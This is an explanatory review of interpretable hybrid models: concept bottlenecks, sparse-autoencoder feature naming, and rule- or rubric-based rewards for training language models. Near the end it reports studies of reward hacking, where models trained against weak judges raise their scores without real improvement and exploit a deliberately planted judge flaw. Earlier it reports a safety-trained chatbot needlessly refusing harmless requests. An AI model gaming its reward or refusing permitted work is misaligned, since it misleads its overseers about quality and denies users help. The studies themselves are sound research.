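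The explanation is mostly linear algebra. Suppose CLIP represented each image by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and two meaningless phrases gave the scores *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the scores is *a*, and half the difference is *b*. A linear model on the scores can therefore make any prediction that a linear model on *a* and *b* can, whatever the phrases mean. Small versions of CLIP use 512 numbers per image, so 512 different phrases can preserve nearly all the information. The choice of phrases matters only when there are too few to do this, such as 64, which have to discard most of the information.

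Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that label-free bottlenecks have the same weakness. If *W₁* computes the concept scores from an image's vector *v* and *W₂* computes the prediction from the scores, then

*W₂*(*W₁v*) = (*W₂W₁*)*v*

and the two layers are equivalent to a single one. On 100 ImageNet classes, such models scored over 85% with random strings of letters as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law.

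Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the part that computes the concept scores, so that the two layers no longer merge. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowers accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, where guessing would get 1%. The choice of concepts therefore matters, but the scores for meaningless strings still carry a lot of information about the correct answer.

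They also test a list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 phrases with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is lower when a few phrases stand out. On ImageNet, the average entropy was 3.66 for sensible concepts and 4.57 for random strings, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 39 and 96 phrases, respectively. The difference was much smaller on the bird photographs, where human-chosen attributes averaged 4.31 and random strings 4.55.

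Random text can work even without a fitted final layer. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), CLIP chose the class whose descriptions best matched the image. Over eleven benchmarks, descriptions made of random words and characters did as well as GPT-3's or better. Linear algebra can't explain this result, which presumably comes from averaging over several phrasings. In both cases, good accuracy doesn't show that the meaning of the words matters, so researchers should also test nonsense concepts.

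### Where does the accuracy on birds come from?

The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 images that most bottleneck research uses. One crowd worker marked the visible attributes in each image. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the 312 attributes and replaced the workers' answers with the majority answer for the species. Every image of a species therefore has the same concept labels, so a bird photographed from behind can be labeled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible.

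Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) that these species labels match the workers' answers for individual images only about 82% of the time. A network that reported what each image shows should therefore match the species labels about as often. Bottleneck models match them about 95% of the time, which suggests that they recognise the species and report its typical features. Workers' mistakes explain some of the mismatch between labels and answers, but even the answers the workers were most certain of matched the labels only 84% of the time.

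Saralajew and colleagues then predicted the species from the workers' answers alone. Their best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a jointly trained bottleneck. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit on what the concepts can predict, because the workers' answers contain errors and a soft score can capture real detail that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Still, the concepts that people marked explain only about half of the model's accuracy.

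To find where the rest came from, the researchers limited how much of the image each concept score could use. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

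Most of the information about the species came from outside the small patches. Some of that information was probably legitimate, since a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. Changing the network may also have had other effects. The effect of joint training is clearer. When the researchers added it to the 33-pixel version, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55% and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

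Even with small patches, a score could come from the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, scores for head features peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body features peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head alone is often sufficient to identify a species, so the network also used it to score the body, wings and tail. Training on the workers' answers for individual images reduced this reliance on the head.

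The audit also covered *concept embedding models*, which give each concept a hidden vector as well as a visible score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. When trained on the individual answers, the model identified 67.5% of the birds, while a linear classifier using only its visible scores identified 52.2%. The vectors, which users can't read, seem to account for the difference.

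### Do yes/no answers cure leakage?

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the hint in the bunting's score of 0.2. It should also stop the random-word trick, because a judge asked whether an image shows a meaningless string will presumably always answer no. However, the answers together can still reveal the label.

The audit measured how well a classifier could identify the species from a model's scores before and after rounding.

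| Model and training labels | Soft scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, individual images | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, individual images | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint bottleneck, species-level | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, species-level | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With species-level labels, rounding removed almost nothing. The network had learned to recognise the species and output its typical features, which identify the species even when each is rounded to 0 or 1. Eight yes/no features are enough to distinguish 200 species, since 2⁸ = 256, and these models have 112.

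A judge model could do the same. If it identifies a bird as a Savannah sparrow, it may answer that the breast is striped because that is typical of the species, even when the breast is out of view. Similarly, if a clinical note names a disease, the judge may report a typical symptom that the note never mentions. Asking each question separately wouldn't prevent this, because the note would still name the disease.

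One way to detect the problem is to remove the evidence and run the judge again. In the complaint example, the company could delete only the sentence about the burned hand. If the judge still reports an injury, it is relying on something else, perhaps the customer's angry tone or the name of a product that often burns people.

Hard answers can also reduce accuracy, as McInerney and colleagues found with clinical notes. In the audit, they reduced it by up to 13 points. Neither result shows whether the lost accuracy had come from leakage or from legitimate uncertainty, such as a judge's doubt about an ambiguous note. The loss can be small, since BC-LLM classified birds with hard answers about as well as an ordinary image network, though its judge may have recognised some of the species.

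Some researchers argue against removing all leakage. Saralajew and colleagues cite Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 argument that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. If two diseases differ only in an unlisted symptom, a model restricted to the list can't tell them apart. Users who accept leakage for the sake of accuracy should know that the model's stated reasons are incomplete.

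### Can better training keep the concepts honest?

One repair, proposed in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), is to have an expert choose which concepts can affect which classes and give the network no other connections. For example, only the concept "tops" may affect the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. The paper defines leakage as accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts. If the three classes are equally common, knowing that a garment is a top allows only 33% accuracy among them, so a model that scores 80% has leakage of 47 points. Blocking connections stops irrelevant concepts from contributing, but a soft score for "tops" could still vary with the type of garment. The design can also include a separate channel for information that the concepts lack, which at least keeps that information out of the concept scores.

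Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage during joint training. For each concept, they add

[(*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)) / *H*(*y*)]²

to the training error, where *I* measures how much a score reveals about the label. The penalty is zero when the model's score reveals as much as the true value. They trained a model on news articles with pictures, using concepts such as "athletic performance". Early in training, this concept's scores differed between articles about food, music and technology, although it should be about equally irrelevant to all three. Later, the scores for the three topics nearly merged. In a test of the penalty's effect, average leakage fell from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

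On a harder task with 15 bird species, independent training scored 66.2%, the complete method 79.3%, and an unrestricted network 91.3%. The complete method thus recovered about half of the accuracy lost with independent training.

Moreau and colleagues also simulated corrections by replacing the model's scores with the "true" ones. As they corrected more concepts, their model's accuracy rose, while the accuracy of a competing method with more leakage fell. However, the true scores for the news articles were similarities calculated by CLIP and a text network. The test therefore shows that the model uses its concepts as those networks measure them, which may differ from what a person means by the words.

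In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues have experts label the concepts in a few hundred images. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that makes similar predictions for similar inputs, extends these labels to images with similar vectors. With labels for 7% of the bird photographs, the method's best version reached an F1 of 0.89 for concepts, compared with 0.48 for the label-free bottleneck.

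It also reached an F1 of 0.88 for species. Since the workers' answers for individual images allow only about 37% accuracy, its concept scores probably contain much information about the species beyond the named features. The study measured how accurate the concepts were and how much they overlapped, but not leakage from the label. Whether the explanations are faithful therefore has to be tested separately from whether the concepts are accurate.

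### Do people decide better with these models?

Explanations that people like don't always come from the most accurate models. In *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared the concepts that two bottleneck models listed for the same image and chose the more useful explanation. All three annotators agreed on only 31% of the 900 comparisons. Five small vision-language models then scored explanations from more designs. On 100 ImageNet classes, the most accurate design (84.1%) received the lowest explanation score, while the highest went to a design that predicts from a caption of the image and was 75.1% accurate. The vision-language models matched about 71% of people's clear preferences, where chance is 50%. These scores measure how convincing an explanation is, so they don't establish that the model used the concepts it listed.

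Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether these models help people make decisions. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The bottlenecks had only six concepts each and were trained independently, so correcting a concept by hand had a clear meaning.

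| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw the concepts did better in both studies than those without any support. They did not do significantly better overall than participants who saw only the label. However, each group had fewer than 100 people, so a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected. Concepts did help with emails that the model misclassified, where participants were right 68% of the time with visible concepts and 55% with the label alone.

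Participants were more likely to change a concept when the model had it wrong. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. Accuracy on the sparrows was 88% when participants changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On the emails, accuracy was about the same in both cases (82% and 83%).

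The best evidence that corrections help comes from the sparrow study. After Bogani and colleagues excluded the 35% of participants who never changed a concept, the rest were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.049). The participants who made changes may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy on the emails. But careful people might gain more on an unfamiliar task, so the email result doesn't rule out that explanation. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and had checked the labels by hand.

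## Can such a program show what a trained network has learned?

Suppose a company already has a network that sorts its complaints and wants a hybrid program only to explain that network. The program has to reproduce the network's outputs, including its mistakes, whereas the programs described so far mostly had to predict facts about the world, such as a diagnosis. How closely a program reproduces the network's outputs is called its *fidelity*.

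In this invented example, a network is meant to escalate complaints about injuries. Because injured customers are usually angry, the network has learned to escalate angry complaints instead.

| Complaints | Number | Right decision | Network | "Reports an injury" | "Is angry in tone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, angry | 45 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Injury, calm | 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
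| No injury, angry | 15 | no | yes | no | yes |
| No injury, calm | 35 | no | no | no | no |

A program that tests only for injury gives the right answer on all 100 complaints but matches the network on only 80. One that tests only for anger matches the network on all 100, although just 80 of its answers are right. Anyone who used the more accurate program to explain the network would wrongly conclude that the network relies on injury.

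Fidelity also depends on the test cases. Both programs match the network perfectly on the 80 complaints in the first and last rows. Only calm letters about injuries and angry letters about something else can distinguish the programs. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept frustration* that a simple model fitted to a network after training is not guaranteed to describe it accurately.

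### From a network's features to questions in words

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a complete route from a network's numbers to tested questions. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with text embeddings of 1,536 numbers each from an OpenAI network. To make them readable, a *sparse autoencoder* first translates each embedding *e* into a list of features *z* and back again:

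*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*(*e* − *b*) + *c*)),  *ê* = *Vz* + *b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative values. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make the squared difference between *e* and *ê* small. Because the autoencoder must rebuild each embedding from a few features, a feature often comes to represent one recognisable property. The autoencoder for restaurant reviews had 1,024 features, with at most 32 active in any review. A smaller autoencoder might have one feature for prices, where a larger one has separate features for high and low prices.

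Next, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights picks the 20 features that best predict an outcome, such as the star rating. For each feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and makes three attempts to describe the difference, for example as "mentions food poisoning". GPT-4o-mini, the judge, applies each description to 200 texts, and the description that best matches the feature becomes its name. Finally, the judge applies all 20 names to new texts, and a second regression tests which ones predict the outcome. This last step uses an ordinary linear model over verbal predicates, without the autoencoder.

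A theorem connects the feature to its name. Let *Z* be 1 when the feature is active and *Ẑ* be 1 when the name is true of the text. The separation *S*(*Z*) is the difference in the average outcome *Y* between texts with *Z* = 1 and texts with *Z* = 0, ignoring the sign. If *Y* lies between 0 and 1, then

|*S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(*Ẑ* = 0), P(*Z* = 0))

Precision and recall here measure how well the name predicts whether the feature is active. Suppose a feature separates refunded complaints from others by 0.40, its name has precision and recall of 0.9, and the feature and the name each apply to a tenth of complaints. The right-hand side is then 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the name must separate refunded complaints from others by at least 0.40 − 0.11 = 0.29.

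Real names match less well. In a test on restaurant reviews, the best of ten candidate names had a median F1 of 0.79, which would make the right-hand side of the bound at least 0.21. Most of the useful names for news headlines had a separation below 0.2, so a bound that loose would guarantee nothing about them. The experiments support choosing names by how well they match more strongly than the bound does. For 17 of 20 features, the best-matching name predicted ratings better than the worst-matching one.

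Movva and colleagues compared four methods on three tasks: predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per task. The table shows how many were still significant when all 20 were included in one regression on new texts.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost for speeches |
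|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam, the vector search of Zhong and colleagues | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic, which clusters texts by topic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a model with labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs requires little language-model computation because it selects features before any language model reads the texts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HypoGeniC, whose hypotheses were generated with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The totals also overstate the number of distinct findings. Several of the 15 hypotheses about reviews concern rude or unprofessional staff, and with 10,000 new reviews, even near-duplicates can pass the test.

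A hypothesis can also be significant for an uninteresting reason. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, presumably because Republicans controlled Congress in 2005–07 and handled its routine business. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the selection step to let researchers account for such factors.

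All three tasks measure accuracy, because clicks, ratings and parties are facts about the world. A researcher who wants fidelity can use a network's outputs as *Y* instead. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies similar features to language models' answers and reports, for example, that Grok 4 asked users for more context more often than GPT-5 did, by about 46 percentage points.

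### What does a reward signal favour?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses. A network called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for readable patterns in seven datasets of such choices. The 32 features of their autoencoder described how the two responses in a pair differed. GPT-5 named the features, and a logistic regression estimated each one's effect on people's choices, holding response length constant.

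On average, the features ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a reward model and 50% for guessing. Their improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of the reward model's. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, people preferred refusals when the request was violent or illegal.

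These findings are about people, and a reward model trained on the same choices may have learned something different. In one dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the questions. A network could learn from this to penalise irrelevance, or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. A regression on the human choices can't show which of these the network learned. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* examines the trained network itself. It uses simple predictors to estimate the feedback from the network's internal activity, then compares the estimates with the true feedback.

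Retraining provides more direct evidence. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena's votes chose correctly on only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. So the votes that the feature identified had caused much of the model's unsafe behaviour.

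Another option is to make the features part of the reward model, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does. GPT-4o names each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature associated with human approval responds to structured, analytical text about calculations or programming. GPT-4o can still misname a feature, but the reward model does use that feature.

### Building the concepts into a language model

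*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* applies the same idea to models that classify or write text. Its classifier is a label-free bottleneck for text, in which a layer added to RoBERTa learns to reproduce the concept scores. Before training, the method sets a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT listed that concept for a class other than the text's own.

This model correctly classified 98.1% of Yelp reviews and 94.5% of news articles, compared with 97.8% and 95.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa. Setting scores to zero improved accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but this step uses the correct label, which risks leakage.

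Because the concepts are part of the computation, removing one shows what it contributed. When the researchers removed "overpriced", 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of these as complaining about prices. Removing a concept from a program fitted to an already trained network would not show what it contributed to the network's output, because the network itself would not change.

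Writing text is harder because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. The version built on Llama 3 8B therefore has unnamed features alongside the named ones, and it could learn to use only the unnamed ones. To prevent this, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the concept from the unnamed features, while training those features to reduce its accuracy to chance. They then switched on one concept, such as sports, and checked whether the model wrote about it. With four news topics, it did so 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. With 14 categories of encyclopedia article, it did so 76% of the time, compared with 21%.

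The text became somewhat less natural. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose from 12.5 to 18.3 for news and from 6.6 to 13.0 for reviews. The researchers consider this harmless because garbled text can have a perplexity of about 500. A more serious limitation is that the only named concepts were the datasets' labels, so most of what determines each word remains unnamed. *Concept Layers* (2025) also criticises the design for being specific to one task and for adding concepts only at the last layer.

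Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) describes a later and larger attempt, a language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, whose output users can trace to concepts. The company reports performance in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. A forum poster objects that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its output. Users can test this by suppressing a concept and checking whether the text changes as they would expect from the concept's name.

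### What the words leave out

A name may describe only a feature's strongest examples. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4o would give the name "articles about Napoleon" to a feature that responded to European leaders in general, because the top examples happened to share that narrower topic. Drawing examples from the top 20% or 50% of the texts that activated the feature, instead of the top 10%, gave broader names, but someone still had to decide how broad a name should be.

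Statistical tests of names can be lenient too. In the preference study, Movva and colleagues kept a name if the judge's answers correlated significantly with the feature on 300 pairs. With 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which accounts for only about 3% of the feature's variation. They accept that short descriptions are incomplete and advise users to read examples across a feature's whole range.

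Some features have clear names that nobody would have thought to list. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model learned without supervision, including British spelling and broken text encoding. Other features may have no short name. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) reports that only a fraction of an autoencoder's features reappear when it is retrained from a different random start. Two runs on the same network can therefore yield different vocabularies.

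A missing concept can also distort the relationship between the named ones. Parisini and colleagues imagine a believer in a flat Earth who locates things by their distance from the North and South Poles. Moving towards one pole normally means moving away from the other, but a diver gets closer to both. Without depth as a third concept, the other two seem to contradict each other.

Their test compares two named concepts, *r* and *l*, with an unnamed feature *j*. It reports a conflict if

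sign(sim(*r*, *l*)) ≠ sign(sim(*r*, *j*) · sim(*l*, *j*))

where sim is positive for concepts that push the prediction in the same direction and negative for opposed ones. The two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Depth reduces both, so the right side is the product of two negatives, which is positive. In 50 simulations, the resulting score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one. The test can reveal that a question is missing, though people or a language model still have to find words for it.

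This suggests using a sparse autoencoder to find questions and a judge to answer them, as HypotheSAEs does. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones.

### Is the explanation circular?

One objection is that the readable program explains one opaque network by using another. Nobody can follow how GPT-4o-mini classifies a review as mentioning food poisoning, or how the original network predicts the rating.

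The usual reply is that the judge's task is smaller, and people can check its answers. Anyone can tell whether a review mentions food poisoning by reading it, but a row of 1,536 numbers can't be checked that way. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen answers to a question and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a judge with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Checking 20 questions this way takes 6,000 short readings, which is feasible.

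The reply fails if the question is as broad as the original task. One of HypoGeniC's questions was whether a review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The answers alone explained 67% of the variation in ratings, because the judge had in effect predicted the rating. The weight on such a question is readable but explains almost nothing. Users can check for this problem by testing how well each question predicts the outcome on its own, although a narrow question might also predict well if it identifies the real cause.

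People must also do the checking, but studies often leave much of it to other models. In the preference study, a language model judged that 60% of people's own explanations for their choices matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed interpretable and 41 of them helpful, but a feature can be easy to understand and still have the wrong name. If the model that names the features and the model that checks the names make the same mistake, the check will miss it.

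Even if every answer is correct, the answers show only that the concepts apply to the texts. In the complaint example, people could confirm every answer about injuries, and the program would still misdescribe a network that responds to anger. To test this, the company could rewrite a calm report of a burned hand in an angry tone without changing the facts. If the network escalates only the angry version, the answer about injury can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both versions.

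## What happens when a model is trained against such a program?

The programs described so far judged texts whose authors didn't know the questions. Developers can also use such a program to train a language model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several replies to a request, the program gives each reply a score, called the *reward*, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program consists of verbal predicates, the developers can read the criteria they are rewarding. However, training reinforces any reply that the judging model credits by mistake.

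### Rewarding good refusals

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a hybrid program to train OpenAI chatbots on when and how to refuse requests. Developers often rely on human ratings for this, but raters fill any gap in their instructions with their own preferences. For requests about self-harm, some of OpenAI's raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

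The program breaks the rules for a good reply into *propositions*, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". For each one, it uses the probability that a judge model answers "yes". It scores how well a reply fits each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define the class, then rescales the five scores so that they add up to 1.

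The total reward for a reply *c* to a request *p* is

*R*(*p*, *c*) = *R*ᵣₘ(*p*, *c*) + Σ *wᵢ* φ*ᵢ*(*p*, *c*)

where *R*ᵣₘ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness. The features φ*ᵢ* are the probabilities of the propositions and classes, and the *wᵢ* are their weights. There are 20 features for requests that the chatbot should refuse outright, 23 for those that need a gentler refusal, such as requests about self-harm, and 18 for those it should fulfil.

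Suppose a user asks for malicious code, and the chatbot refuses but insults the user's morals. In a simplified program with three classes, the judge gives "refuses" a probability of 0.9 and "judgmental" 0.8. The ideal class gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the unacceptable class gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.2 and 0.8. Mu and colleagues tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed replies. With these weights, the program's reward is 0.2 − 0.8/3 ≈ −0.07. The table adds two other replies and invented helpfulness scores.

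| Reply | Helpfulness score | Program's reward | Total | Total with weights ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 8.87 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.13 | −0.47 |
| Malicious code | 1.5 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −8.50 |

With the smaller weights, the malicious code scores higher than the judgmental refusal because the reward model rates it so highly for helpfulness. The larger weights rank the replies correctly. In the actual experiments, 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style with the smaller weights and 67.5% with the larger ones.

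Fitting the weights to data raised this to 76.7%. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four replies of known quality. For every pair in which reply *a* should beat reply *b*, the fitting procedure reduces the loss

max(0, 1 + *R*(*b*) − *R*(*a*))

which is zero once *a* leads by at least 1. In the "Total" column, the polite refusal leads the code by only 0.57, so the loss is 0.43. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

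### Did the chatbot improve?

Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to refine the judge's prompts. On these replies, average accuracy over all propositions was 43.8% for the smallest judge, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two, and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. The smallest judge did worse than random guessing. It was right about threatening language only 2.9% of the time, presumably because it answered yes to almost everything. The largest judge's accuracy ranged from 82.9% on whether a reply was complete and accurate to 99.6% on threatening language.

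Researchers from the team then compared three trained chatbots without knowing which had written each reply.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it weights unsafe replies and needless refusals equally. The lead of 97.1 over 91.7 comes entirely from fewer needless refusals. The chatbot trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused even to explain how to steal a base in baseball. A company that considers unsafe replies much worse than needless refusals might still prefer it.

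This table probably overstates how well the helpfulness-only chatbot performs. The judge model classified only 69.3% of its replies to 790 unsafe requests from real conversations as free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human ratings.

### Changing a rule without new labels

If OpenAI decided that refusals no longer needed an apology, its developers could edit the definition of the ideal class, refit the weights and retrain the chatbot. Human ratings collected under the old rule would still favour apologies, so the developers would have to replace or relabel those ratings.

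Mistakes in human ratings can also be hard to notice. The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on such ratings refused every harmless request in their test. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was bad. The researchers discovered this only after training. The rule-based program penalises every needless refusal.

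People can also read the weights, but a concept's weight may not show its full effect. "Judgmental", for example, affects the reward both through its own weight and through the classes it helps define.

Some of these advantages disappear if the rules only help to label data. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) choose the five most informative rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of replies, use them to decide which reply is better, and train a reward model on the results. Choosing rules for each pair avoids applying irrelevant ones, but changing a rule means relabelling the data and retraining the reward model.

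### A checklist for every question

Mu and colleagues could use fixed lists of propositions because good refusals have much in common. Good answers to medical questions don't, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate checklist, or *rubric*, for each question. The model based its 7 to 20 criteria on a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets:

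*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

In one question, a user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A reply that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, although the user asked for the dose.

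The method still improved a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with training on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions. Both gains come from a version where the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, which makes the reward harder to analyse than a weighted sum. A single small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31% may reflect that judge's quirks. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

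Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

### Why accuracy on ordinary text isn't enough

Suppose a judge wrongly credits 5% of ordinary replies with meeting some criterion. If the model writes 16 replies to each question, a common number in this research, the chance that at least one is wrongly credited is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶), assuming independent errors. Training then makes replies of that kind more common. The 5% rate describes the model's replies before training and can become badly outdated as they change.

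In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models from different companies check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three checkers rejected.

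| Training judge | Agreement with the checkers before training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credits were wrong. The share of wrong credits rose in the same way when the trained models were larger, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as crediting a reply that met only part of a criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

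An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large difference. On replies by GPT-4 models that medical experts had graded, the weak judge matched the experts with an F1 of 76.3 and the strong judge with 80.2. The three checkers scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so they were hardly closer to the experts than the strong judge. The checkers may share some of the strong judge's errors, which would make its results look better than they are.

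In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when training Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored the same replies as a check. On HealthBench's hardest questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Consistently stricter judging by Claude would explain lower scores throughout, but not a decline while GPT-4o-mini's scores rose.

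A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of the cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to the judge, a bonus for a superficial feature of the reply. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the worst medical case, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the flaw raised it to 47.4.

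### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

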